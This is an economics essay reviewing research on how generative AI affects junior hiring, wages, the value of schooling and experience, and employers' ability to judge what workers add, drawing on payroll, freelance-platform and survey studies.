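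The pandemic is harder to dismiss as an explanation. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, had risen about 13 points above its earlier level. It has fallen about 30 points since then. The first 13 points of the fall could be a return to normal, which was roughly complete by November 2022. A January 2026 paper is therefore right that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT, but the other 17 points of the decline need another explanation.

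Remote work is a third possible explanation, because beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet and firms may not want to train them from a distance. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably after accounting for remote work. In ADP's records, the same adjustment reduces the shortfall only from 18 to 15 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found an effect of AI exposure, so the results probably differ because of the data.

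Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation weakens the result most, halving the shortfall to about 9 points. Something other than AI may have hurt educated young people, such as lost learning during the pandemic. Or AI may replace what people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that the question is open and that no single study can settle it.

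### Firms that adopted AI

Comparing occupations cannot show whether the firms that use AI are the ones that stopped hiring. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, revised May 2026) uses firm-level data, combining the LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms with almost 200 million job postings. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for somebody to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up under 4 per cent of the firms in the data but about 16 per cent of the employment.

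Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9 per cent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept rising as before. The result holds when juniors are compared with seniors at the same firm in the same quarter, which removes anything that affected the whole firm, such as a bad year. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that junior employment at adopters had been unusually sensitive to past surprises in interest rates.

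The wording of job advertisements is more direct evidence on the remaining-work claim than any headcount. After 2023, firms that had adopted AI increasingly left tasks that AI can do out of their junior advertisements but not their senior ones. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no measurable sign that senior tasks had started to appear in the junior advertisements, as they should have if juniors were moving up to the remaining work. Junior jobs at these firms seem to have lost tasks without gaining senior ones. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report a different change in China, where employers now ask more often for creativity and problem-solving and less often for documentation and design.

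Hosseini and Lichtinger also ranked juniors by the prestige of their universities. Relative employment fell most for those from mid-ranked universities and less for those from the most and least prestigious. Perhaps the mid-ranked graduates offered employers neither a prestigious degree nor low pay, which would fit the interchangeability argument. But the profiles do not include earnings, so this is a guess.

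The decline began in the first quarter of 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and could do little of a junior's job unaided, so it is doubtful that AI had already replaced many juniors. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms were anticipating what AI would be able to do. A firm that expects to need fewer juniors in two years, and finds dismissals expensive, has reason to stop hiring now. If this is right, the early decline reflects managers' expectations of AI rather than work it had already taken over, and it could reverse where those expectations were wrong. Given how much the models have improved since 2023, many of those managers may prove right.

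### Danish pay records

Denmark has better data on who uses AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, lawyers, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

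Users earned more than non-users, but they had done so before chatbots existed. After allowing for that, the effect on pay and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent by December 2024. The effect was also close to zero for daily users, people who reported large time savings, people whose employers had bought tools and offered training, and workers in marketing and software, where Danes negotiate their pay individually. About 98 per cent of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings.

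This is a problem for the hopeful half of the claim. If software frees people for their most valuable work, the heaviest users should be earning more after two years. It is weaker evidence about the other half. When a cheap machine makes a skill common, the price of that skill falls for everyone who sells it, including people who never use the machine. If only one of two accountants in the same town used it, both would lose income, and comparing them would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard partly address this by also asking non-users, 99.5 per cent of whom reported no effect. People would notice a pay cut, but they might not notice that a rise was smaller than it would otherwise have been.

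The Danish study also contradicts the American one on junior hiring. Young people's share of employment in exposed Danish occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 per cent, but it fell just as much at workplaces that did not encourage chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard can rule out an effect of encouragement larger than a third of a percentage point. A 9 per cent fall, like that at the American adopters, would lower an 8 per cent share by about 0.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

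The two studies may be measuring different things. The American study counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for a specialist to rebuild its work around AI. In the Danish study, 43 per cent of workers had an employer that encouraged chatbots, which did not necessarily change how anyone's job was organised. Danish firms may also have held back on hiring whether or not they used AI, much like the American firms that made forecasts. The Danish records stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents became common in offices.

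Danish chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, often to IT support or office work, where newcomers need no formal qualification. The earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. They gained by entering work that they might not have been able to do before, rather than by concentrating on what was left of their old job. People who change jobs often get a rise anyway, so AI may not account for all of the 12 points.

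Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, some of them new. According to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the study, about a third of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing AI output and checking that it followed the rules, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into the way the office works. A list of the old tasks that were not automated would omit these new ones.

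### Book learning and experience

A worker's age reflects both what they learned at school and what they learned on the job, and AI may affect the two differently. A February 2026 study by J. Scott Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, separates codified knowledge, which a textbook can teach, from tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Davis estimates how much tacit knowledge an occupation needs from its experience premium, which is how much more its experienced workers earn than its beginners.

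In jobs with a low experience premium, greater AI exposure is associated with slower wage growth. In jobs at the 90th percentile of the premium, it is associated with wage growth about 0.2 percentage points faster. Davis concludes that AI replaces both beginners and experienced workers in low-premium jobs, but replaces beginners and helps experienced workers in high-premium jobs. Davis told Fortune (2026) that beginners are experts in book learning, which AI can easily automate.

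According to the same study, as reported by Dallas Express, average weekly pay rose by 7.5 per cent across the United States after autumn 2022, but by 8.5 per cent in the most exposed industries and 16.7 per cent in computer systems design. Davis argues that pure automation would have reduced both jobs and pay. But average pay also rises when an industry hires fewer beginners, because they earn less. If an industry with 90 experienced workers earning 100 each and 10 beginners earning 60 each let the number of beginners fall to eight, its average pay would rise by 0.8 per cent. That would account for most of the one-point gap between the most exposed industries and the country as a whole, but not much of the rise in computer systems design.

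*Practice Makes Perfect* (Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero, 2026) directly measured how much more people earned for each extra year of schooling or experience, before and after ChatGPT. It counted experience as years since leaving school and used the hourly pay of about 656,000 Americans in a government survey that ran from 2018 to June 2026. It compared the most exposed quarter of the workforce, which includes software developers, financial managers and lawyers, with the least exposed quarter, which includes lorry drivers, building labourers and waiters.

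The pay gain from each year of schooling fell from 7.5 log points to 6.9 in the exposed occupations (a log point is roughly 1 per cent) and stayed at 1.7 in the unexposed ones. After accounting for other differences, the estimated fall is 0.55 log points. Four years of university added about 30 log points to pay in an exposed job before the fall and add about 28 now, so the degree has kept most of its value.

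Experience moved in both directions. For someone three years out of school, one more year became worth 0.26 log points more than before, and for someone 25 years out it became worth 0.12 less. The change passes through zero at about 18 years. It would be easy to read this as the point where careers start to suffer, but it is only the point where an additional year stops being worth more than it used to be. The gains from earlier years are still there. The last two columns of this table follow from the study's estimates by simple arithmetic:

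| Years since leaving school | Change in the value of one more year | Change in pay relative to a beginner | Change in a graduate's pay relative to the unexposed trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.31 | 0 | −5.9 |
| 3 | +0.26 | +0.9 | −5.1 |
| 15 | +0.05 | +2.7 | −3.2 |
| 25 | −0.12 | +2.4 | −3.5 |
| 35 | −0.29 | +0.3 | −5.6 |

The figures are in log points. What gained value was the early years of experience, not the people who had none. Beginners did worst.

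Part of this pattern fits the remaining-work claim. Levy Yeyati and colleagues explain that when a machine supplies textbook knowledge, that knowledge becomes less scarce, and the judgement people acquire in their first years of practice becomes worth more. They add that some of what long-serving staff know concerns older ways of working and becomes obsolete. This fits the claim badly, because on that claim one would expect the most experienced people to gain the most, whereas the table shows the smallest loss in mid-career. Graduates in exposed jobs lost ground at every stage, including the one where their experience gained the most value.

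The losses in the last column, however, depend on the comparison group. Pay in low-wage jobs rose unusually fast after the pandemic, so a lawyer's pay can fall behind the trend for waiters for reasons unrelated to AI. The price of schooling is less open to this objection, because the method compares people with different schooling in the same occupation.

A different weakness is that the survey hides the exact pay of the highest earners, who make up more than a tenth of the exposed group, and that the rules for hiding it changed in April 2023. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimate the hidden pay statistically. If they use the single figure that the survey assigns to all top earners in a month, the fall in the value of schooling shrinks from 0.55 to 0.09. That test is harsh because it erases any pay difference between more and less educated top earners. Applying the old limit to all years gives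 a more reassuring 0.53. Another working paper, which used the same survey but treated top earners differently, found the value of education rising.

The results for experience don't depend on this, but the early-career gain is much weaker under Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, and the late-career loss seems to have begun before ChatGPT. More flexible statistical curves also show experience gaining value early and losing it late, but they differ on where the turn comes, so 18 years is a rough figure. Firms that hire fewer beginners may also be choosing better ones, which would change the estimates even if the value of a year of experience stayed the same.

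### An investment firm's estimate of lost pay

In May 2026 Amodei borrowed an argument from the Jevons paradox made by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management. Slok published a gloomier result in July. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude to identify the highly exposed ones. They report that real wage growth in the exposed occupations declined by 6.7 per cent after 2023, with no effect on the number of jobs. The decline was 10.7 per cent for the lowest-paid quarter and 24.3 per cent for service workers, with no significant effect for top earners.

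A 6.7 per cent decline in wage growth is ambiguous. If pay was growing by 1 per cent a year after inflation and that growth slowed by 6.7 per cent, someone on $70,000 would lose about $50 a year. But Edlich and Slok estimate a total loss of $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, which only makes sense if pay is about 7 per cent lower than it would have been.

This result would fit the interchangeability argument almost perfectly: employers keep the same staff and pay them less, but spare the people at the top. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, links it to a separate survey in which half of American workers said they were resisting new AI tools, and 45 per cent gave fear of becoming replaceable as a reason for holding back.

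Independent research supports the direction of the effect more than its size. Mireia Giné and José Azar of IESE Business School, with Javier Sanz-Espín, found that pay and movement between jobs declined in the industries most exposed to AI, as described in IESE's *How AI is depressing wages and job mobility* (2025). The decline was worst among junior workers, who are often among the lower-paid. Klein Teeselink and Carey also found that advertised wages fell in occupations where AI could do the expert tasks.

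By contrast, ADP's payrolls show small differences in base pay between exposed and unexposed jobs, and the Danish records show none between users and non-users. Levy Yeyati and colleagues find losses, but theirs are largest for the most educated, while Apollo's are largest for the lowest-paid. Apollo's estimated loss of nearly a quarter among service workers would be hard to miss in any payroll. Until someone else finds it, the figure is better treated as one firm's estimate. Apollo's method also classifies jobs by how people were already using Claude towards the end of the period.

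### When the job behind the title changes

All these pay comparisons assume that a job title covers the same tasks before and after, but firms can redraw jobs, as in Gans's example of the hospital and its radiologists. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* models a job's pay as depending on its most expert task. If tasks have moved between jobs, a regression of pay on AI exposure that uses the old task lists can therefore give an effect with the wrong sign.

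In a made-up example, work at expertise level 4 pays $40,000, level 6 pays $60,000, level 7 pays $70,000 and level 9 pays $90,000. Associates at a law firm do tasks at levels 4 and 6, so they earn $60,000. Partners do tasks at levels 7 and 9 and earn $90,000. Software then takes over the level 6 task.

If nothing else changes, associates are left with level 4 work and their pay falls to $40,000. If the firm instead gives them the partners' level 7 task, their pay rises to $70,000. In a regression, automating associates' most expert task would then appear to raise their pay by $10,000. But pay at each level of expertise has not risen, so the increase doesn't show that the work left after automation became more valuable. Associates earn more because they are doing a different job under the same title. Some people who held the old job may also be unable to do the new one, and their pay drops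 out of the average.

The firm might instead give the remaining level 4 task to the partners and eliminate the associates' jobs. Partners would still earn $90,000 and associates would disappear from the wage data, so the regression would show no effect on pay.

Gans also finds that a small improvement in technology can shift many tasks between jobs while saving a firm very little money, so modest productivity gains do not show that tasks are still divided between jobs as before. Studies that have only pay and job titles cannot distinguish the two cases of the law firm, but researchers can address this by tracking tasks as well. Hosseini and Lichtinger did this with job advertisements and found that junior jobs lost tasks without gaining senior ones, which resembles the second case more than the first.

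### The case that little has happened

Peter McCrory, head of economics at Anthropic, reviewed 18 months of the company's research in July 2026 and saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June. It had not risen faster among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates than among others, and McCrory did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. McCrory also noted that no occupation in the government's database has all its tasks done by Claude, and that people who know their subject get better results from it. These views seem at odds with what Amodei, McCrory's employer, was saying at the time. But McCrory agreed that firms had become less willing to hire young people for jobs exposed to AI.

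Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) argues that AI is changing work without eliminating whole occupations, and relies on Garicano and colleagues' distinction between a task and a job. The Dallas Fed's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, 2026) found that exposure was linked to falling employment only among younger workers, and judged the effect on total unemployment to be slight. Research on whole sectors is more mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites a study by Johnston and Makridis in which employment rose with exposure.

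These findings are strong evidence against mass unemployment so far, but the remaining-work claim predicts a change in who gets hired and what they earn, not mass unemployment. That change can happen while total employment stays level. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the workforce in ADP's sample, so even a large fall in their hiring barely changes the average. The unemployment rate is a particularly poor measure of the effect on them, because official surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, and a graduate who has never had one is in neither the exposed nor the unexposed group.

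## How employers judge what a worker adds

Employers can hire or reward people for the tasks machines do badly only if they know who is good at them. Finished work used to be fairly good evidence, since a clear and accurate report usually had a competent author. Now two analysts can hand in equally good reports even though one corrected a wrong table in a software draft and the other submitted a software draft without reading it. A manager can't tell how much each analyst added without knowing what the software would have produced alone, and few managers know that. If pay depends on what employers can see, someone can add a great deal and earn nothing extra. The problem is worst in hiring, where the employer knows least about the person.

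### Cover letters that took ninety seconds

Clients on the freelance platform Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes of posting a job, according to Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* Each applicant names a price and writes a short proposal, similar to a cover letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million of these applications, for about 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the writer had read the job description and responded to it. Text copied almost word for word from an earlier proposal got no marks for tailoring.

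Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when the average bid was about $149. Applicants spent about a minute and a half on average reading the job description and writing the proposal, and half spent less than 45 seconds. But those who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, and a tailored proposal showed the client that they had spent the time. Economists call this a signal, and it works because it takes good workers less effort to send than bad ones.

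In April 2023 the platform introduced a button that writes the proposal. Proposals written with it scored an average of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By spring 2024 a one-standard-deviation better score was worth only $15, and the score no longer predicted whether the client would be happy with the work. Workers who spent more time on an application still did better work afterwards, but clients could no longer see this, because the AI-written proposals that took longest tended to score lowest.

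Galdin and Silbert's most quoted figures come from a simulation. They estimated a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and then removed all written proposals from it. Clients hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, and average pay fell by 5 per cent. Able workers lost out because they tended to charge more and could no longer show why. Ratings and other visible facts about a worker accounted for only about 3 per cent of the differences in ability, so clients could not tell workers apart, and workers of very different ability competed on price.

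The real market changed less than the simulated one. Proposals kept some of their value, and clients were no more sensitive to price in 2024 than before ChatGPT. The lowest bidder won 16 per cent of awarded jobs, down from 24 per cent, although the number of applicants per job had doubled, which lowers any one bidder's chances. The simulation therefore estimates what would happen if proposals became worthless and clients found nothing to replace them.

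### Turning to past work

Clients on the same platform found a partial replacement. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) followed 5.8 million bids for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the new button, and clients could not see who had it. The button made proposals much more tailored to the job, especially for workers whose earlier proposals had been generic.

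After the launch, the link between a tailored proposal and a reply from the client fell by 52 per cent, and the link with getting the job disappeared. The link with replies also fell by 36 per cent for proposals written without the button, so people who still wrote their own lost part of the benefit of tailoring. Clients who had hired on the platform before discounted tailoring more than newcomers did. They gave more weight to reputation, a score based on past work and reviews. Its link with getting a reply rose by 22 per cent, but its link with getting the job hardly changed.

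Cui and colleagues found no change in bids, pay, or the share of jobs that clients filled and workers completed. Galdin and Silbert's simulation, by contrast, showed a 5 per cent fall in pay, probably because clients in Cui and colleagues' study could still use reviews. Cui and colleagues warn that the shift may favour established workers over newcomers, and that first-time job seekers have no reviews. Their data cover only five months after the launch.

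Workers sent more than three-quarters of the AI-written proposals within a minute of generating them, but spending longer was still associated with winning more work. When the same worker spent about three minutes longer than usual, the chance of winning the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average chance of only 0.44 per cent. However, people probably spend longer on jobs that suit them, so the editing may not have caused the difference.

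Reputation's growing weight seems to contradict the Upwork study, in which ratings and credentials lost weight along with self-descriptions. Part of the difference is in what the studies measure. Cui and colleagues compare applicants for the same job, while Siddiq and Zhang count contracts won, a number that also depends on how many jobs there are. Suppose freelancers with good records win 20 contracts in a trade and the rest win 10. Clients then come to value a good record more, raising the ratio between the groups from 2 to 2.2, but the total falls from 30 contracts to 24. Those with good records now win 16.5 and the others 7.5, so the lead shrinks from 10 contracts to 9 even though clients value a good record more.

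That cannot be the whole explanation, because strong profiles on Upwork also lost some of their proportional lead. I suspect the rest comes from what AI could do at the time. In 2023 it made applications easy to write, but a client who wanted a website still needed somebody who could build one, so a record of finished websites became more useful. By 2026 AI could do much of the work in trades such as translation, so clients needed less skill from the people they hired and had less reason to look for proof of it. The timing fits, since the Upwork effects were largest in the year to March 2026, but neither study tests this explanation.

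### How well employers judged applicants before

Evaluators may not have been good at judging what a worker adds even without AI. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) recruited 343 people to write pitches for a job or a start-up, some in a field where they had experience and some in one where they had none. The writers drafted each pitch alone and could then use ChatGPT to improve it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing estimated how likely it was that each writer had worked in the field. These evaluators knew which pitches ChatGPT had helped with.

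ChatGPT made the pitches look about 4 per cent better and raised the evaluators' errors by 4 to 9 per cent, depending on the measure. The evaluators' average estimate of the share of writers who were experts stayed at 45 per cent, close to the true half, but they were less sure which writers were the experts. They were willing to pay about $39 for a background check or a market study, up from $37.

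The evaluators' errors were large even without ChatGPT. Cowgill and colleagues scored each estimate by the squared distance from the truth, so zero is perfect and a confident wrong answer scores close to 1. The evaluators averaged 0.30 without ChatGPT and 0.31 with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance on this measure. Someone who ignored the pitches and answered "50 per cent" every time would have scored 0.25. The pitches did contain a little information, but the evaluators read too much into it. They put the chance of experience above 60 per cent for 36 per cent of the experts and 32 per cent of the others.

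AI can also make applicants easier to tell apart if it helps experts more than novices. Suppose an expert's letter would score 7 without AI and a novice's 4. If AI lifts them to 8 and 7, the gap shrinks from 3 points to 1. If it lifts them to 10 and 5, the gap grows to 5 and the reader can judge more accurately. Cowgill and colleagues found that AI narrowed the gap on average but widened it among writers from non-English-speaking countries, where experts gained much more than novices. They suggest that experts who struggle with general English may still know their field's vocabulary, which helps them direct ChatGPT.

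Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026), in *Labor market signals*, asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write a cover letter in an hour, and gave some of them ChatGPT. Recruiters from four large companies, including Philips and PwC, marked the letters without knowing which students had ChatGPT. They gave those students higher marks, and the weaker writers gained most, but they were no more likely to invite them to an interview. ChatGPT had improved the standard parts, such as the introduction, while the recruiters cared more about why the student wanted the job. Several students had asked ChatGPT for help with that part and got little out of it. They were using GPT-3.5, so a current model might do better.

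In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at identifying which letters ChatGPT had helped to write. When Abbas Nejad and colleagues told them which ones it had, they rated the best unaided letters more highly and were more likely to invite those writers. An excellent unaided letter therefore still has value, provided the recruiter knows it was unaided.

### Lower pay for people who use AI

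Once someone is in the job, the employer has months of their work to look at and may know how much of it involved AI, which can count against them. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies in which 4,956 participants consistently set lower pay for workers who had used AI than for those who had not. This held for full-time, part-time and freelance workers, and for bonuses as well as required payments. Some of the studies involved real money for gig workers. Participants paid less regardless of how good they thought the output was, and Kim and colleagues link this to how participants judged the worker's effort and control.

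Paying less for work done with AI may be reasonable. If the client could have got the same text from the software, the worker added little, and the first step of the interchangeability argument predicts a low price. But a client who knows only that a worker used AI can't tell what the software would have produced alone. A client who cuts pay for that reason alone treats the analyst who found the wrong table the same as the one who pasted the draft.

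Some of the reaction to people who use language models has little to do with the value of their work. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could give up some of their own money to reduce the earnings of others who had used a language model for a task. Some did, although they gained nothing from it.

The penalty for using AI may fade as more people use it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review four pieces of code, each with a note on whether its author had used AI. The note did not measurably change their opinion of the code or its author. Almost 98 per cent of these engineers used AI to write code. In an earlier study at a large Chinese technology company, reviewers rated engineers who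 used AI as 9 per cent less competent, and nearly all of that difference came from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

The Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the AI label. Butler and colleagues did not check, and only 12 per cent of the written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI. The engineers did notice the coder's rank. When the same code was attributed to a "Level 1" engineer rather than a "Principal", they rated it less readable and less secure, and its author less skilful. Reviewers who couldn't see what a person had contributed seem to have used rank as a guide, which disadvantages juniors in particular. But the rank label did not change whether they would recommend the author for a job.

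### Using less AI to look better

Workers who expect a penalty can hide their AI use or cut it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested what happens when they cannot hide it. Almog hired 450 Americans on Upwork to sort images into categories. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. The job paid $10, and 30 per cent of the workers would be offered $20 to repeat it, based partly on a human resources specialist's assessment. For some workers, the specialist saw only how accurate they were. For others, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer, and the workers knew this.

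Workers whose switching was visible adopted the AI's answer in 26.2 per cent of cases, compared with 30.5 per cent for the others, and their accuracy was lower, at 76.4 per cent compared with 79.1. They spent slightly longer on their first answers, but these were no better, and they were no more selective about when to take the AI's advice. They relied less on the AI even though they had been told that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI. Almog also had specialists reassured about the workers' good records on Upwork, but this made no difference.

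Almog then asked workers which trait they wanted the public feedback on their profiles to emphasise. The share who chose confidence in their own judgement more than doubled if the feedback would also show how much they had relied on AI. Their fear of looking reliant on AI seems justified. When some of the workers came back and rated one another, they treated three extra uses of the AI's advice as slightly worse than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on picking the most accurate person.

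The employer in this experiment got worse work by measuring how much of it came from the AI. The result is narrow because sorting images takes little judgement and the AI recommends a single answer, so anyone can count how often a worker takes it. AI use is harder to measure in a consultant's report, so a consultant can hide it more easily but has more trouble getting credit for using it well.

Freelancers often hide their AI use, according to *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), because their next job depends on what clients think of them. The same paper cites research suggesting that people penalise novices more than established professionals for work that looks AI-generated, while experienced workers can sometimes present their AI use as a sign of sophistication. If so, two people can use the same tool in the same way and get different credit for it.

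In an online experiment reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026), workers who knew that AI would assess them produced more, but the quality was lower for a given quantity. They were also more likely to use outside tools such as chatbots, although this does not appear to explain the difference in quality.

### What employers plan to do

Surveys of employers can show whether firms intend to treat workers as replaceable once software can do their tasks. For *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar surveyed German tax advisers, who often employ several clerks, between November 2024 and April 2025. They sent the questionnaire to more than 80,000 addresses from the official register of everyone licensed to practise. The advisers estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations a computer could do. Brüll and colleagues then showed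 a random selection of them a government research institute's estimates: 100 per cent for tax clerks, 80 for certified tax assistants, 62 for tax advisers and 57 for auditors.

The advisers had guessed much lower, and those who saw the figures raised their estimates, more for clerks and assistants than for their own profession. They did not change their plans for hiring or dismissals, and actual vacancies showed no change either, but they expected more revenue and profit. German tax advisers charge by a fixed fee schedule, so most of the increase would have to come from each clerk serving more clients. Yet they expected almost no extra wage growth, even though clerks had been hard to find for years.

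An employer can therefore believe that software could do all of a clerk's core tasks and still plan to keep both the clerk and most of the gain. This fits a wage markdown better than either half of the remaining-work claim, because the clerk neither earns a premium for the remaining tasks nor loses the job. The design isolates the effect of the advisers' beliefs well because the advisers who saw the figures were chosen at random. But the answers are forecasts for about three years ahead, from people who chose to reply, in a profession with regulated prices. In a market where clients can push fees down, cheaper work might lead to smaller staffs. Advisers who already used AI regularly reacted differently, planning fewer dismissals but also less hiring.

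They also expected new tasks, such as checking that work complies with the law and writing instructions for AI, and planned more training. A clerk's value would then depend partly on tasks that current job descriptions don't include.

### Rules that make staff prove AI cannot do the work

A few companies have adopted policies based on the claim that a worker's value lies in the tasks machines cannot yet do. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, published a memo telling staff that teams wanting more people or resources first had to show why AI could not do the work. The memo also said that performance reviews would include questions about AI use. Later that month Luis von Ahn, chief executive of the language-learning company Duolingo, announced that teams could add staff only if they could not automate more of their work.

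It is hard to tell from later staffing what effect these rules had. Shopify's workforce had already shrunk from about 11,600 at the end of 2022 to 8,100 at the end of 2024, after large layoffs and the sale of its logistics business, so a later fall could be a continuation of that trend. After public criticism, von Ahn said in May 2025 that Duolingo was still hiring at the same speed as before. Headcounts also don't reveal how many managers never asked for a post because they expected a refusal.

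The rules apply to new positions, so they are more likely to reduce hiring than to cause dismissals. American payroll records show the same pattern. The rules depend on whether AI can do a job, not on how much better a particular person would do it. Beginners are the hardest hires to justify because AI can do much of their first-year work, and the reason to hire them is what they will be able to do later.

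Reviewing people on their AI use also conflicts with the evidence on pay, because staff who report heavy use follow the policy but give their managers a reason to think they contributed less. The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* describes a worker, Aubrey, who spent over a year finding a faster way to run an expensive process in medical manufacturing. Her manager then asked her to credit Claude with the work when she presented the results to top executives. This is only one worker's account, but the executives would have had no easy way to tell that the year's work was hers.

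## What happens to workers who cannot show it

Aubrey kept her job, and she had a year's work to point to even if Claude got the credit for it. Workers with less to point to may fare worse. Some never get hired, some keep their jobs but earn less than they would have, and others move to other work or end up with none. Averages for an occupation combine these outcomes.

No survey records which workers have failed to show an employer the value they add. Researchers follow the groups most likely to include such people, mainly beginners and people in jobs exposed to automation, so their figures include both good and weak workers.

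### Never hired

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its pre-pandemic trend, according to an estimate reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found. The two organisations wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

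If white-collar employment had continued on its 2005 to 2019 trend, there would now be about 33.4 million white-collar jobs. There are about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. So a little under half of the 1.5 million gap comes from a decline in employment, and the rest is growth that didn't happen.

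The second part depends heavily on the trend assumed. If white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 than before anyway, for example because more people were retiring, the gap would be about 400,000 instead of 1.5 million. The decline of 700,000 doesn't depend on any trend. At roughly 0.6 per cent a year, it is also small enough that firms could have managed it just by not replacing everyone who left.

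The cause of the gap would be unclear even if the gap were well measured. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (February 2026) attributes falling employment in finance, information and professional services to firms correcting overhiring, streamlining their operations and automating work, partly with AI. Output in these industries kept growing, which is consistent with automation but also with firms having had more staff than they needed.

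The evidence on beginners is more directly linked to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole the share was virtually unchanged. If 20 in every 100 advertisements used to be for beginners, a fall of that size leaves 18 or 19. The fall is small compared with the 19 per cent gap in young people's employment in ADP's payroll records, but the average since 2021 already includes the recent bad years, and a share doesn't show how far the total number of advertisements fell.

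Counts of layoffs give a much lower figure. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists found 208,000 corporate layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out hiring freezes, jobs that firms never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. Goldman also modeled AI's net effect on employment in the industries it affects, and estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in June.

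The missing-jobs estimate is seven times Goldman's count of layoffs, but neither is an upper or lower bound on the effect of AI. The estimate includes everything that has slowed office hiring since 2019. Goldman's count relies on the reasons companies give, and a company may prefer to announce that it is adopting AI than that its sales are poor. Those reasons can also change much faster than AI's ability to do office work. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, counted a record 38,579 cuts that companies blamed on AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October.

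Andy Challenger of the same firm has suggested that even where AI isn't replacing the jobs in these announcements, the money that paid for them is going to AI. A company that dismisses 500 people to pay for data centres may honestly attribute the cuts to AI, but the dismissals would not show whether those people's remaining tasks were worth anything.

Steele and Cruz describe contrary evidence from research by the payments company Ramp and the data company Revelio Labs on nearly 22,000 firms. Among firms that had started paying for AI, the third that spent the most increased their staff by 10.2 per cent over two years, mainly in entry-level roles. But these firms spent only about $33 a month per employee, and Steele and Cruz doubt that so little software could cause so much growth. Firms that were already expanding may have bought more of everything, including AI.

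### Kept, but at lower pay

Workers who keep their jobs but become less valuable to their employer are harder to find in the data. Neither ADP's payrolls nor the Danish records show much effect on pay. A gradual loss of value would more likely appear as small pay rises and missed promotions.

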